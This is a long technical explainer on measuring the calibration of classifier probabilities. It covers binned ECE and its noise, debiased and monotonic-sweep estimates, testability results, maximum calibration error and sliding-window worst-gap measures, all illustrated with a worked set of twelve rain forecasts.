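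Equal-mass bins gave estimates closer to the true error than equal-width bins did on all three datasets. The CIFAR classifiers were so confident that most cases fell into the top equal-width bin, leaving too few in the lower bins for good estimates. On ImageNet, where the confidences were more spread out, equal-mass bins had a smaller advantage. The best number of bins grew with the size of the test set, and the upward bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models, as the noise formula predicts.

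In a separate simulation, Roelofs and colleagues measured how many cases it takes to detect miscalibration at all. They spread the predictions evenly between 0 and 1, varied the true error, and accepted false alarms for 5% of calibrated models. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to be above 10% to be detected reliably. Their own measure, the monotonic sweep, missed fewer errors but had the same limits.

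With 15 bins and evenly spread predictions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.07 on 500 cases and 0.016 on 10,000 from sampling noise alone. Many published test sets have fewer than 10,000 cases, so a reported difference of one or two percentage points in calibration error could often be due to chance.

Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether binned error leads to the right choice among three recalibration methods: histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. For each of ten classifiers, they compared the choice based on binned error with the choice based on their best estimate of the true error. With the standard measure, the two choices matched for three classifiers, about as many as random guessing would match. With the monotonic sweep, they matched for those three and four more. Ten classifiers is a small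 sample, though, and the comparison may favour the sweep because the best estimate came from fitted curves that never fall as confidence rises, and the sweep relies on the same assumption.

The two studies are several years old, and their numbers apply to the classifiers and datasets they used. Noise in small samples is still a problem, but recent work suggests that the choice of bins changes a ranking less often than those studies indicated.

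### When the choice of bins changes a conclusion

Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, compared recalibration methods for models that assign a class to every pixel of an image, using brain scans, street scenes and aerial photographs of roads. They used 50 equal-width bins for the main results and repeated the calculation with 20, 30 and 40 bins for a representative subset of the methods. Binned ECE changed very little for most methods, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. They also computed a version that gives every non-empty bin the same weight. Its values changed more, because bins with few pixels count as much as bins with many, but their conclusions stayed the same.

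This is good evidence that the choice of bins can be harmless, but the conditions were favourable. Each pixel is a case, so a single street scene supplies about two million cases. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, but there is still much less noise than in a test set of a few thousand answers. Some of the differences between methods were also large. On the street scenes, one version of temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.012, compared with 0.045 for matrix scaling, which fits many more parameters. The check also started at 20 bins, so it doesn't show how much error the more usual 10 or 15 would have hidden.

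*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (2026) also reports a conclusion that did not depend on the bins. Calibration error was much higher for the positive class than for the negative class with every number of bins and in every family of models, although the models' overall ECE changed moderately with the number of bins.

When a model errs in one direction and by more than the noise, the choice of bins usually changes the measured calibration error but not the conclusion about the model. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so wide and narrow bins give similar results. Comparing binned ECE with the one-bin result, which is the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the overall outcome frequency, is a quick test for this. If the two are close and well above the level expected by chance, most of the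 error is in one direction, and the finding that the model is overconfident or underconfident does not depend on the bins.

Comparisons between recalibrated models are much more sensitive to the choice of bins. Recalibration removes most of the overall error, and what remains is small and often changes sign across the range, so cancellation and noise affect it most. For example, the earlier model that states 95% or 100% confidence has a binned ECE of 0.005 with ten bins and 0.025 with twenty. Suppose a second model gives the same confidences but is overconfident by 0.015 in both groups. Its binned ECE is 0.015 either way, so it ranks worse than the first model with ten bins and better with twenty.

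With a fixed pass mark, such as an ECE below 0.05, a model near the mark can pass with one number of bins and fail with another. The size of the test set matters just as much. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are all near 0.5 would have an average ECE of 0.056 on 500 cases and 0.018 on 5,000. Two papers that test the same model on samples of different sizes can therefore report quite different values even if they use identical bins.

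The noise is worse when binned error is part of a training objective, because a network typically learns from small batches of cases. Some researchers have trained networks to reduce the calibration error measured on batches of 128. Roelofs and colleagues warn that this may not work with batches of fewer than about a thousand, because the estimates are heavily biased.

Anyone who reports binned ECE can calculate the chance level for their own data by keeping the predictions and bins, drawing new outcomes at random with the predicted probabilities, and recomputing binned ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of results that a perfectly calibrated model would produce on that test set. If the actual result lies inside the range, the test gives no clear evidence of miscalibration, though wide bins may still hide errors that cancel. Running the same check with several numbers of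 bins makes it less likely that such errors go unnoticed.

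## Can better bins or bias corrections make the estimate reliable?

Most proposed repairs for binned ECE address either cancellation within bins or chance variation, but not both. The repairs improve estimates for typical classifiers, but no estimate of true ECE can be reliable for every predictor without further assumptions.

### Equal-mass bins and the debiased estimate

Equal-mass bins mainly reduce the cancellation that can occur when opposite errors fall in the same bin. If 90% of a model's predictions are above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put all of those predictions in one bin, while ten equal-mass bins spread them over nine. But chance variation still pushes the estimated calibration error upwards.

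The debiased estimate subtracts the amount that chance adds on average. It uses squared gaps, for which this amount is easy to calculate. Suppose the event has a true frequency of q among the cases that fall in a bin. In a sample of n_b such cases, the outcome frequency has a variance of q(1 − q)/n_b, and the squared gap is too large by that much on average. Since q is unknown, one estimates the variance from the sample and subtracts it:

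debiased squared error = Σ_b (n_b/n) [ (ȳ_b − p̄_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1) ].

Meteorologists proposed this correction in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues brought it to machine learning. The correction matters most when there are many bins, because chance adds about q(1 − q)/n to the weighted squared error for each bin, however many cases the bin holds. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 1,000 predictions near 0.5, sorted into 100 bins, the uncorrected squared error averages 0.025, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.16. The debiased version averages zero and is typically off by about 0.004.

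The remaining error is small because the corrected terms are too high in some bins and too low in others, and these errors partly cancel in the sum. Kumar and colleagues proved that the debiased method therefore needs less data. To estimate the squared calibration error to within half its true value, it needs a number of cases roughly proportional to √B, where B is the number of bins, compared with B for the uncorrected method. They also compared the two methods on a recalibrated CIFAR-10 classifier by drawing samples from 7,000 images. The debiased estimates were much closer to the value for all 7,000, especially with small samples or many bins.

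A corrected estimate can be negative. For the twelve rain forecasts with three equal-width bins, the squared error is 0.028 and the correction is 0.050, which leaves −0.022. This suggests that the forecasts show no more error than chance would produce. But with three equal-mass bins, the corrected squared error is 0.099, or 0.31 after taking the square root. All four days in the middle bin were wet, so the estimated variance there is zero and the formula subtracts nothing for that bin, even though all four days could easily have been wet by chance.

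Debiasing therefore does not stop the result from depending on the bins or prevent cancellation. The proof by Kumar and colleagues covers models that output only B different values. For a model with continuous predictions, the formula estimates the error that remains after binning, which can be far below the true error. Kumar and colleagues also suggest a similar correction for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, but could not prove a guarantee for it.

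### The monotonic sweep

The number of bins that gives the least biased estimate depends on the sample size, the spread of the predictions and the calibration curve itself, which is unknown. The monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues chooses the number from the data:

1. Start with one bin.
2. Add one bin at a time, and each time compute the outcome frequency in every bin.
3. Stop as soon as the frequencies no longer rise, or at least stay level, from the lowest bin to the highest.
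4. Go back to the last number of bins that passed, and report the calibration error for those bins.

Events should happen more often when a model gives them a higher probability, so the sweep treats a drop in frequency from one bin to the next higher bin as noise and a sign that the bins have become too small. Roelofs and colleagues argue that a classifier trained by maximum likelihood, the usual method, should have a rising calibration curve given unlimited data. They accept that this assumption may fail on data unlike the training data.

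For the twelve forecasts, two equal-mass bins have outcome frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3, which increase as the sweep assumes. Three bins have frequencies of 0, 1 and 1/2, so the sweep goes back to two bins and gives an error of 0.05. That estimate doesn't reflect the run of wet days in the middle or the dry days at 0.65 and 0.75. Ignoring them may well be right with only twelve cases, but if the real calibration curve rises and then falls, the sweep can miss much of the error. The estimate also still depends on the type of bin. With equal-width bins, the sweep stops at three and gives 0.167.

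### Kernel estimates

A kernel estimate has no bins. To estimate the calibration curve at a prediction p, it averages the outcomes of all cases and gives more weight to those with predictions near p:

estimated frequency at p = Σ_i K((p − p_i)/h) y_i / Σ_i K((p − p_i)/h).

The function K shrinks as its argument moves away from zero, and the bandwidth h determines how quickly the weights fall off. The calibration error is then the average distance between this curve and the predictions. If K is smooth, a small change in one prediction no longer makes the estimate jump, because there are no bin edges to cross.

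The bandwidth takes over the role of the number of bins. If it is very narrow, each case counts only itself, and the twelve forecasts get an error of 0.367, the same as with one case per bin. If it is very wide, the estimated curve is flat at the overall frequency of 0.5, and the error is 0.217. A flat curve makes even good forecasts look bad. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would get an error of 0.25. (Smooth ECE avoids this by smoothing the residuals instead of the outcomes.)

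### Estimating the error on held-out cases

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a recalibration map, a function that corrects the predictions, on one part of the data and measure the error on another. For each held-out case, they add the residual if the map raises the prediction and subtract it if the map lowers the prediction. They then average these signed residuals to get the estimate.

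If the map moves every prediction in the right direction, the expected value of the estimate equals the true ECE. Each prediction moved in the wrong direction lowers that value, so the estimate is never too high on average. Only the direction of each correction matters, not its size. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the estimate averages zero.

Binned ECE adds up signed residuals in the same way, but it sets each bin's sign using the outcomes of the same cases, so chance raises the estimate. Using held-out cases to set the signs removes this upward bias but introduces a downward one. Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator is unbiased, even in the simplest possible setting.

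When an estimate is too low on average, a large value almost certainly means the model has a real calibration problem. A small value is much weaker evidence of good calibration, because the map may have missed the errors.

### How the estimates compared

In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the sweep with equal-mass bins had the least bias in small samples, and the debiased estimate with 15 equal-mass bins was next best. Averaged over classifiers and sample sizes, the sweep's bias was about 31% smaller than the debiased estimate's. The sweep's results also varied less from sample to sample, except with four bins or fewer. However, the simulated calibration curves all rose, which favours the sweep.

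The kernel estimate did much worse than the others on all three image datasets. Roelofs and colleagues tested a version whose rule for choosing the bandwidth had worked well in an earlier synthetic example. They attribute the poor result to the confidences of real image classifiers, which cluster near 1. The result is evidence against that bandwidth rule, not against kernel estimates in general.

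Even a better estimate can be very uncertain when the sample is small. With 200 cases, Roelofs and colleagues found that a standard binned error of 12% could come from a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the predictions were distributed. The sweep reduced this ambiguity but did not eliminate it.

Peng, Alamzadeh and Ester, in *Better Calibration Error Estimation for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the debiased estimate and the sweep err in opposite directions on uncalibrated and recalibrated models. This is a serious drawback when measuring how much recalibration helped. They propose replacing bins with overlapping groups of nearest neighbours, and report that this reduces both kinds of error.

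In the newest comparison, Berta and colleagues also simulated outcomes from real classifiers. Their estimator was among the most accurate of 17 for yes-or-no outcomes and the most accurate of five for outcomes with several classes. It is currently the best-supported choice for a single estimate of true ECE, although the evidence comes from its designers.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that ordinary binned ECE converges to true ECE as the amount of data grows and the bins narrow, under the same limit on the curve's slope that Futami and Fujisawa assumed. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* shows that the sampling bias in squared ECE fades if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. But nobody can check from a finite sample whether the curve's slope stays within the assumed limit.

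### Testing for perfect calibration

Like the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, T-Cal, which Donghwan Lee and colleagues published in 2023, tests only whether chance could explain the sample's departure from perfect calibration. They also worked out the smallest miscalibration that any test can reliably detect from a given number of cases, assuming that the calibration curve is smooth. Without such an assumption, outcomes at one prediction provide no information about outcomes at neighbouring predictions, so pooling them is not justified.

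The result of such a test also depends on the sample size, so a model can fail while a worse calibrated one passes. Suppose one model always predicts 50% for events that happen 52% of the time, and its test set has 50,000 cases. The expected gap is about nine standard deviations, so any reasonable test will reject calibration. Another model always predicts 50% for events that happen 58% of the time, an error four times as large, but its test set has only 100 cases. The expected gap is then 1.6 standard deviations, and a standard test at the 5% level will miss it nearly two times in three.

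*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to tests of zero error in general. Such tests can be very good at detecting miscalibration, but they aren't designed to compare how badly two models are calibrated. Lane adds that tests for comparing two models exist but are much less common, because it is hard to work out what chance alone would produce. Passing a test of zero error also doesn't show that the error is small. Someone deciding whether to use a model usually needs evidence that its error is below a tolerable level, such as 0.05.

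### Why true ECE is not testable

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call a measure testable if a finite sample is enough to check whether its value is below a chosen level c. The check must be reliable for any population the sample might come from, without assumptions about the calibration curve.

With a testable measure, a practitioner could guarantee good calibration. They could train a model on half of the data and check its calibration error on the other half. If the error were clearly below c, they would keep the model. Otherwise they would replace it with a constant prediction, the overall frequency of the event, which is always close to calibrated in a large sample. Either way, the final predictor would have a low calibration error with high probability.

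Rossellini and colleagues proved that for true ECE such a guarantee is possible only for a restricted kind of predictor. Suppose a procedure takes n cases and returns a predictor whose true ECE is at most c with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the population. Then for every population,

probability that S ≤ n² is at least 1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n)/σ².

Here S is the number of distinct values needed to cover a share 1 − γ of the predictions, for a small γ of our choice, and σ² measures how unpredictable the outcomes are among the most predictable share γ of the cases. If c and δ are small and the outcomes are not nearly certain, the procedure must usually return a predictor with at most about n² distinct values. That rules out logistic regression and Platt scaling, whose outputs vary continuously.

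The reason is that a continuous predictor rarely gives the same prediction twice. Imagine that every outcome is a fair coin flip and a predictor always gives probabilities extremely close to 0.5, no two of them equal. Its true ECE is almost zero. Now imagine a second population, a fixed list of a trillion cases, where one coin flip per case settled the outcomes in advance. Each prediction belongs to a single case, so the event either always or never happens at that prediction, and the true ECE is about 0.5.

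A sample of 10,000 cases can show which of the two populations it came from only if it includes the same case from the list twice, and the chance of that is about 1 in 20,000. Without a repeat, no calculation on the sample can distinguish a true ECE of zero from one of 0.5.

The n² in the theorem comes from the same arithmetic. If a predictor uses N values equally often, a sample of n cases contains about n²/(2N) pairs with matching predictions. When N is much larger than n², the sample probably contains no matches. This agrees with Gopalan and Hu's result that the number of cases needed can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

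The theorem's constants are loose. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25, so the formula gives no information once c and δ add up to more than about 0.046. For example, it gives no information about a guarantee that ECE is below 0.05 with 95% probability. But for predictors that never repeat a value, the two-population example rules out a guarantee for any c below 0.5. Having fewer than n² values is also necessary but not sufficient for measuring the error.

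Chirag Gupta, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proved an earlier version in 2020. They showed that if a recalibration method always maps different model outputs to different probabilities, it cannot guarantee that ECE shrinks to zero for every population as the data grow. Rossellini and colleagues show that their own theorem implies this result. Their theorem also adds a limit for any given sample size.

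One way around the limit is to use a predictor with few distinct values. Kumar and colleagues designed a recalibration method that produces one. It fits a smooth function to the model's outputs, as Platt scaling does, then divides the function's outputs into B equal-mass bins and replaces each output with the average in its bin. The final predictor has only B values, so errors at different values can't cancel within a bin, and the debiased estimate measures the predictor's true calibration error.

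The method also needs less data than histogram binning, which uses the observed frequency in each bin. To reach an error of ε with B bins, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² + B cases, while histogram binning needs B/ε². For 100 bins and an error of 0.05, that is 500 cases instead of 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 images for recalibration and 100 bins per class, the method's calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 35% lower than that of histogram binning. However, all cases in the same bin get the same probability, which loses some information when there are few bins.

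Another way is to use a different measure. Rossellini and colleagues show that distance from calibration, which is how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated, is testable for every predictor. Cutoff calibration error, which measures miscalibration on the worst interval of predictions, is also testable for every predictor.

### Upper bounds under weaker assumptions

Few people would expect a real calibration curve to jump between 0 and 1 at every prediction, as it does in the example with a trillion predetermined outcomes. A reasonable response to the theorem is to rule out such curves, but assuming that the curve is continuous isn't enough. Ciosek and colleagues cite a proof by Lee and colleagues that some continuous curves still make every estimator fail, even with unlimited data. They therefore limit how much the curve can vary and derive upper bounds on true ECE that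 hold with a chosen probability at any sample size.

Their weaker assumption is bounded variation, meaning that all the rises and falls of the curve add up to no more than some known number V. If a higher prediction never means a lower frequency, the total is at most 1, so V = 1 is enough. The curve may still have sudden jumps. Nobody can verify the assumption from a finite sample, but Ciosek and colleagues argue that it is plausible for a classifier trained to separate positive from negative cases.

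To compute the bound, the method fits a step function to the outcomes in one part of the data, penalizing the total size of its steps. The flat stretches act as bins whose edges are determined by the data. The method then averages the distance between the predictions and this step function over the other part of the data, and adds safety margins for possible errors in the fitted function and the average.

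The margins are large. With V = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the error of the fitted curve gives a margin of 0.24 for 10,000 cases and 0.045 for ten million. So even a perfectly calibrated model tested on 10,000 cases could not get an upper bound below 0.24.

Their preferred method adds a little random noise to each prediction before anyone uses it. The noisy predictor's calibration curve is a weighted average of the original curve over neighbouring predictions, which smooths out sudden swings. If the noise has width h, the slope of the new curve cannot exceed 1/(2h), whatever the original curve looked like, so nobody has to assume that the new curve is smooth. A kernel estimate of the curve, with margins based on the known limits, gives the upper bound.

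The bound applies only to the noisy predictor, so people have to use that one. Ciosek and colleagues tested how much the noise reduces performance on film reviews, spam detection and CIFAR pictures. With a noise width of 1/64, or about 0.016, the classifiers ranked positive cases above negative ones almost as well as without noise. They had been trained to allow for the noise, which took almost no extra computation.

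Tests on four synthetic calibration curves, whose true error could be calculated, measured how tight the bounds were. The noise method came closest to the true error, but it needed about ten million cases to get within 0.01 to 0.02. Its gap is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of cases. If the same rate holds for smaller samples, a test set of 10,000 would leave a gap of 0.1 to 0.2, more than the whole calibration error of many models.

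Ordinary binned ECE was very competitive on three of the four curves. On the fourth, its error stayed large no matter how much data was added, and this could not be detected from the estimate. The noise method also gave the lowest upper bounds on four real datasets of Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, online comments and phishing. These bounds are practical for a company that logs millions of predictions with known outcomes. With a test set of a few thousand questions, the remaining options are to rely on an estimate without a guarantee, reduce the predictions to a few distinct values, or use a measure other than true ECE.

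## How does a sliding window look for the worst local error?

An average can hide a large error that affects few cases. If a model is off by 0.30 on 2% of its predictions and perfectly calibrated elsewhere, its true ECE is only 0.006, but anyone who relies on those 2% still gets badly wrong probabilities. Some measures therefore report the largest local gap instead of the average.

### The gap in the worst bin

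The maximum calibration error, or MCE, uses the same bins as binned ECE but keeps only the largest gap:

MCE = max_b |ȳ_b − p̄_b|.

For the twelve rain forecasts with three equal-width bins, it is 0.183. (The abbreviation is ambiguous. Lane also lists a "marginal classification error" with the same initials, which averages over classes and has nothing to do with a worst case.)

Valdenegro-Toro recommends considering MCE in risk-averse applications, where an average might hide a large error. Lane also thinks MCE may suit safety-critical systems best, but warns that it is highly sensitive to bin placement on small test sets.

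The MCE of the twelve forecasts is 0 with one bin, 0.05 with two, 0.5 with three equal-mass bins and 0.70 with five equal-width bins. Splitting a bin can never lower MCE, because the original gap is an average of the two new signed gaps, so at least one of them must be as large in absolute value. Binned ECE stops rising after five bins, but MCE keeps rising to 0.75 with one case per bin, where it equals the largest absolute residual.

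Bins with few cases cause most of the trouble with MCE. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, and only four fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, all close to 0.55. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, the outcome frequency in that bin can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so it differs from 0.55 by about 0.20 on average. A gap of that size in four cases adds less than 0.0001 to binned ECE, but it can easily determine MCE on its own.

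For this reason, some researchers don't report MCE. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) compared methods of training image classifiers on four datasets and reported three versions of ECE but not MCE. They argue that sparse bins or rare events can influence MCE disproportionately and make the assessment unstable or misleading. They accept that MCE can add useful information in high-stakes settings, but not as the only measure.

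MCE can also be too low. Imagine 10,000 predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model is calibrated except between 0.55 and 0.65, where events happen 20 percentage points less often than predicted. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.6, which splits this region in half. Each half shares its bin with an equal number of calibrated cases, so both bins show a gap of about 0.10, and MCE is about 0.10 instead of 0.20. A bin from 0.55 to 0.65 would show the full gap, but nobody would know in advance to use those edges.

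### Moving the window one case at a time

A sliding window avoids fixed edges. The method sorts the cases by prediction and groups them into overlapping windows of a chosen size s. The first window holds cases 1 to s, the next holds cases 2 to s + 1, and so on. With n cases there are n − s + 1 windows, and each has a gap, just as a bin does. With windows of four, the twelve forecasts give nine gaps.

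| Cases | Predictions | Sum of residuals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.80 | 0.200 |
| 2–5 | 0.15 to 0.42 | −0.17 | 0.043 |
| 3–6 | 0.25 to 0.48 | +0.50 | 0.125 |
| 4–7 | 0.35 to 0.52 | +1.23 | 0.308 |
| 5–8 | 0.42 to 0.58 | +2.00 | 0.500 |
| 6–9 | 0.48 to 0.65 | +0.77 | 0.193 |
| 7–10 | 0.52 to 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.125 |
| 8–11 | 0.58 to 0.85 | −0.83 | 0.208 |
| 9–12 | 0.65 to 0.95 | −1.20 | 0.300 |

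One can summarise these gaps by their average or by their maximum. The average is the older idea and goes back to Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2004), in *Data mining in metric space*, a comparison of ways to score supervised learning. Writing ȳ_w and p̄_w for the outcome frequency and mean prediction in window w,

average window gap = (1/(n − s + 1)) Σ_w |ȳ_w − p̄_w|.

The sliding average for the table above is 0.222. The three equal-mass bins are the first, fifth and last rows, and their average is 0.333. The sliding average is lower because several of the windows in between mix wet and dry days, whose residuals cancel.

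Lane lists this measure as CalBin, but the formula in the review is different. It sums the distances between a window's outcome frequency and each prediction in the window, without dividing by s, and leaves out the last window. As written, it gives 0.875 for the twelve forecasts and could reach s, or 100 for windows of 100 cases. Dividing by s gives 0.219, which is close to 0.222 in this example, but comparing the frequency with individual predictions penalises a calibrated forecaster whose predictions vary within a window. Anyone implementing CalBin from the review should therefore check which version they want. Lane calls the choice of s arbitrary and cites one study that used a tenth of the cases.

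A sliding average reduces the jumps at bin edges. If two neighbouring cases swap places, only two windows change members: the one that ends between the two cases and the one that starts there. If the predictions are nearly equal, each window's gap changes by at most about 1/s, so the average changes by at most about 2/(s(n − s + 1)). The limit for binned ECE was 2/n, roughly s times as large.

However, the method gives less weight to cases at the ends of the list. Case 1 is in only one window, while case 5 is in four. This can matter when people act on a classifier's most confident predictions.

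Peng and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour bins, which treat the ends differently. As Lane describes their measure, ECE-KNN, every case gets its own bin, containing that case and the k cases with the closest predictions. The rest of the calculation is the same as for binned ECE. With k = 3, cases 1 and 2 both get the window 1–4, so that window counts twice. The windows 5–8 and 9–12 also count twice, and the result rises from 0.222 to 0.25. Choosing k is still partly manual.

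### The largest gap over all windows

The worst-window gap is the largest gap instead of the average. For windows of four it is 0.5, at predictions from 0.42 to 0.58, where it rained every time. The calculation is quick because it does not have to add up each window from scratch:

1. Sort the cases by prediction and compute each residual.
2. Keep a running sum: R₀ = 0, and R_k is the sum of the first k residuals.
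3. For each starting point a, from 0 to n − s, compute |R_{a+s} − R_a| / s. This is the gap for cases a + 1 to a + s.
4. Report the largest value, along with the predictions in that window and the sign of the difference.

For the twelve forecasts, R₄ is −0.80 and R₈ is 1.20. The difference is 2.00, and dividing by four gives 0.5. After sorting, the whole search takes a single pass through the data. (Divided by n, these running sums are the cumulative differences that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues plot.)

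In the earlier example with a bad region between 0.55 and 0.65, one window of 1,000 cases would cover the region exactly, so the worst-window gap would be about 0.20. In the example by Nixon and colleagues, where 450 wrong answers and 550 right ones nearly cancelled in a single bin, any window containing only wrong answers has a gap of 0.52.

The window size still has to come from somewhere, and it affects the result as much as the number of bins did.

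| Window size | Average gap | Largest gap | Predictions in the worst window | Forecasts there were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.367 | 0.750 | 0.75 | too high |
| 2 | 0.312 | 0.700 | 0.65 to 0.75 | too high |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.527 | 0.42 to 0.52 | too low |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.500 | 0.42 to 0.58 | too low |
| 6 | 0.110 | 0.233 | 0.25 to 0.58 | too low |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | all | right on average |

The window size also changes which error appears worst. The largest gap comes from forecasts that were too high around 0.7 with windows of two, and from forecasts that were too low around 0.5 with windows of four. Both patterns are in the data, but a single maximum can show only one of them, so the whole list of gaps is worth checking.

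Windows can also have a fixed width on the probability scale instead of a fixed number of cases. A fixed width is easier to interpret, since "within 0.1 of this prediction" means the same thing for every model, but the number of cases varies, and sparse regions cause the same problems as sparse bins. With a width of 0.2, the worst window for the twelve forecasts runs from 0.6 to 0.8, with two cases and a gap of 0.70. If every window must hold at least three cases, the largest gap falls to 0.527 and is found among the wet days in the middle.

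Fixed-count windows, like equal-mass bins, can split tied predictions arbitrarily. Suppose 500 answers all have a confidence of 0.95 and 485 of them (97%) are right. If the software happens to put the 15 wrong answers first, only 85% of the first 100 are right, and the gap in that window is 0.10. The real gap is 0.02, in the other direction. Letting windows start and end only where the prediction changes avoids this, though some windows may then hold more than s cases.

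The worst-window gap combines the maximum from MCE with a sliding window, but it is not a standard measure. Lane's section on overlapping bins covers only CalBin and ECE-KNN, both of which average the gaps. The worst-window gap also lacks published tests like those for binned ECE. It seems more useful for finding where a model is miscalibrated than for ranking models.

Plots with moving windows are more established. The R package `probably`, part of the tidymodels collection, includes a function for them in *R/cal-plot-windowed.R*. By default the windows are 0.1 wide and start 0.05 apart, so each overlaps the next by half. The windows at 0 and 1 are half as wide because the scale ends there. The function plots the event rate in each window with a 90% confidence interval. The user compares the curve with the diagonal, but the function does not compute the maximum gap between them. It places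 each rate at the window's midpoint instead of at the mean prediction, which can move a calibrated model off the diagonal by up to 0.05. Plotting points at bin centres causes the same problem.

Those intervals cover one window at a time. Someone who scans the whole plot and picks out the worst point needs a stricter standard.

### Why chance inflates a maximum

Chance affects a window the same way it affects a bin. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the outcome frequency in a window of 100 predictions near 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.05.

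The largest of several gaps is bigger than a typical one, since it takes only one unlucky window to produce it. For m windows, its expected value is at most

√(2 ln 2m) × the standard deviation of one window.

The formula uses 2m because each of the m windows can be off in two directions. The chance that a normally distributed error exceeds x standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), which equals 1 in 2m when x is √(2 ln 2m). For 1,000 predictions near 0.5, split into ten separate windows of equal size, the limit is 2.45 standard deviations, or 0.12. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's average MCE over these ten bins is a little lower, about 0.094, but still more than twice the average binned ECE.

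Sliding windows make the maximum larger still. With 1,000 cases and windows of 100, there are 901 windows, including the ten separate ones. They give far fewer than 901 independent chances of a large gap, because each window shares 99 cases with the next. The upper limit on the expected largest gap also holds for overlapping windows, and for 901 of them it is 0.19. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected worst-window gap is therefore between 0.094, the value for the ten separate windows, and 0.19.

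If the window size stays at 100, a calibrated model looks worse on a larger test set. With 10,000 cases there are 100 separate windows, and the largest of their gaps averages about 0.14 instead of 0.094. If the windows grow with the test set, to 1,000 cases each, the average falls to about 0.03. Setting s to a fixed share of the cases, such as the tenth that Lane mentions for CalBin, is therefore safer than fixing the number. Even then, comparisons of worst-window gaps between test sets of different sizes need to allow for noise.

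A smaller gap can be stronger evidence of miscalibration than a larger one, because confident predictions have less noise. In windows of 100 cases, a gap of 0.06 near 0.95 is 2.8 standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance, while a gap of 0.10 near 0.5 is only two. The worst-window method would select the 0.10 gap. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation would select the 0.06 gap, but the result would measure the strength of the evidence instead of the size of the error.

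### Telling a real gap from noise

The crudest remedy is a minimum number of cases. To bring the limit for ten separate windows near 0.5 down to 0.05, each needs about 600 cases, or 6,000 in total. Lane describes several binning schemes with such minimums:

- One recursive method splits the predictions into ever smaller groups, and its designers required at least 1,000 cases per bin in their experiments.
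- Region-balanced ECE gives equal weight to every bin that has enough cases and ignores the rest.
- *TCE* (2023) sets both a minimum and a maximum. It starts from the groups that isotonic regression produces, which can occasionally be far too small or far too large, and constrains their size so that each estimated frequency stays reasonably accurate.

Requiring a minimum number of predictions in each window can exclude the very cases that motivate a worst-case measure. If a medical model rarely predicts a risk above 0.9, the rule could leave out the few patients with such predictions, who may be the ones who matter most. It would be better to report that there are too few cases to judge calibration in that range.

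Another remedy is to weight the gaps so that short windows do not dominate. Fan Yang and Rina Foygel Barber defined a measure of this kind, the sliding-window norm, in their 2019 work on isotonic regression. It takes windows of every length, multiplies the absolute average in each by an increasing function of the length, and keeps the largest result. They designed it for sequences of numbers in general, but one can apply it to residuals. If the function is the square root, windows of all lengths have the same amount of noise for predictions near a given p. For the twelve forecasts, the four wet days score 0.5 × √4 = 1.00, just ahead of the two dry days at 0.65 and 0.75, which score 0.70 × √2 = 0.99. There are 78 windows in all, and chance alone could produce an expected maximum of up to 1.59. (Weighting each interval by its share of the cases is another option.)

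The most direct check reuses the simulation that gives the chance level of binned ECE, but computes the worst-window gap for each set of simulated outcomes. Overlapping windows, sparse regions and unequal noise need no separate correction, because the simulated data have them too. Lane describes a related method, consistency resampling, which redraws the predictions from the sample before drawing each outcome using a chosen calibration curve. Using the diagonal as that curve simulates perfect calibration.

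Each run of the simulation has to record its largest gap across all windows, not the gap in the window that was worst in the real data. Suppose the largest gap over ten separate windows of 100 cases, all with predictions near 0.5, is 0.12, or 2.4 standard deviations. If the predictions were calibrated, a gap at least that large would occur in a single window chosen in advance less than 2% of the time, but in at least one of the ten about 15% of the time, so it is no reason to reject calibration.

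With only twelve forecasts, we can work out the probabilities exactly. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the four days in the window from 0.42 to 0.58 would be all wet or all dry about 12% of the time, giving a gap of 0.5. The largest of the nine gaps would be 0.5 or more about 20% of the time. The run of wet days in the table is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the forecasts.

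Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, also gives a threshold without simulation. For a calibrated forecaster, the probability of a gap above t in any of m windows of s cases each is at most 2m·e^(−2st²). With 1,000 cases and windows of 100, this bound falls to 5% at a gap of 0.23. With 10,000 cases and windows of 1,000, it falls to 5% at 0.08. These thresholds are stricter than necessary because the formula ignores the overlap between windows, but they hold whatever the predictions are, and they show how much data a worst-case claim requires.

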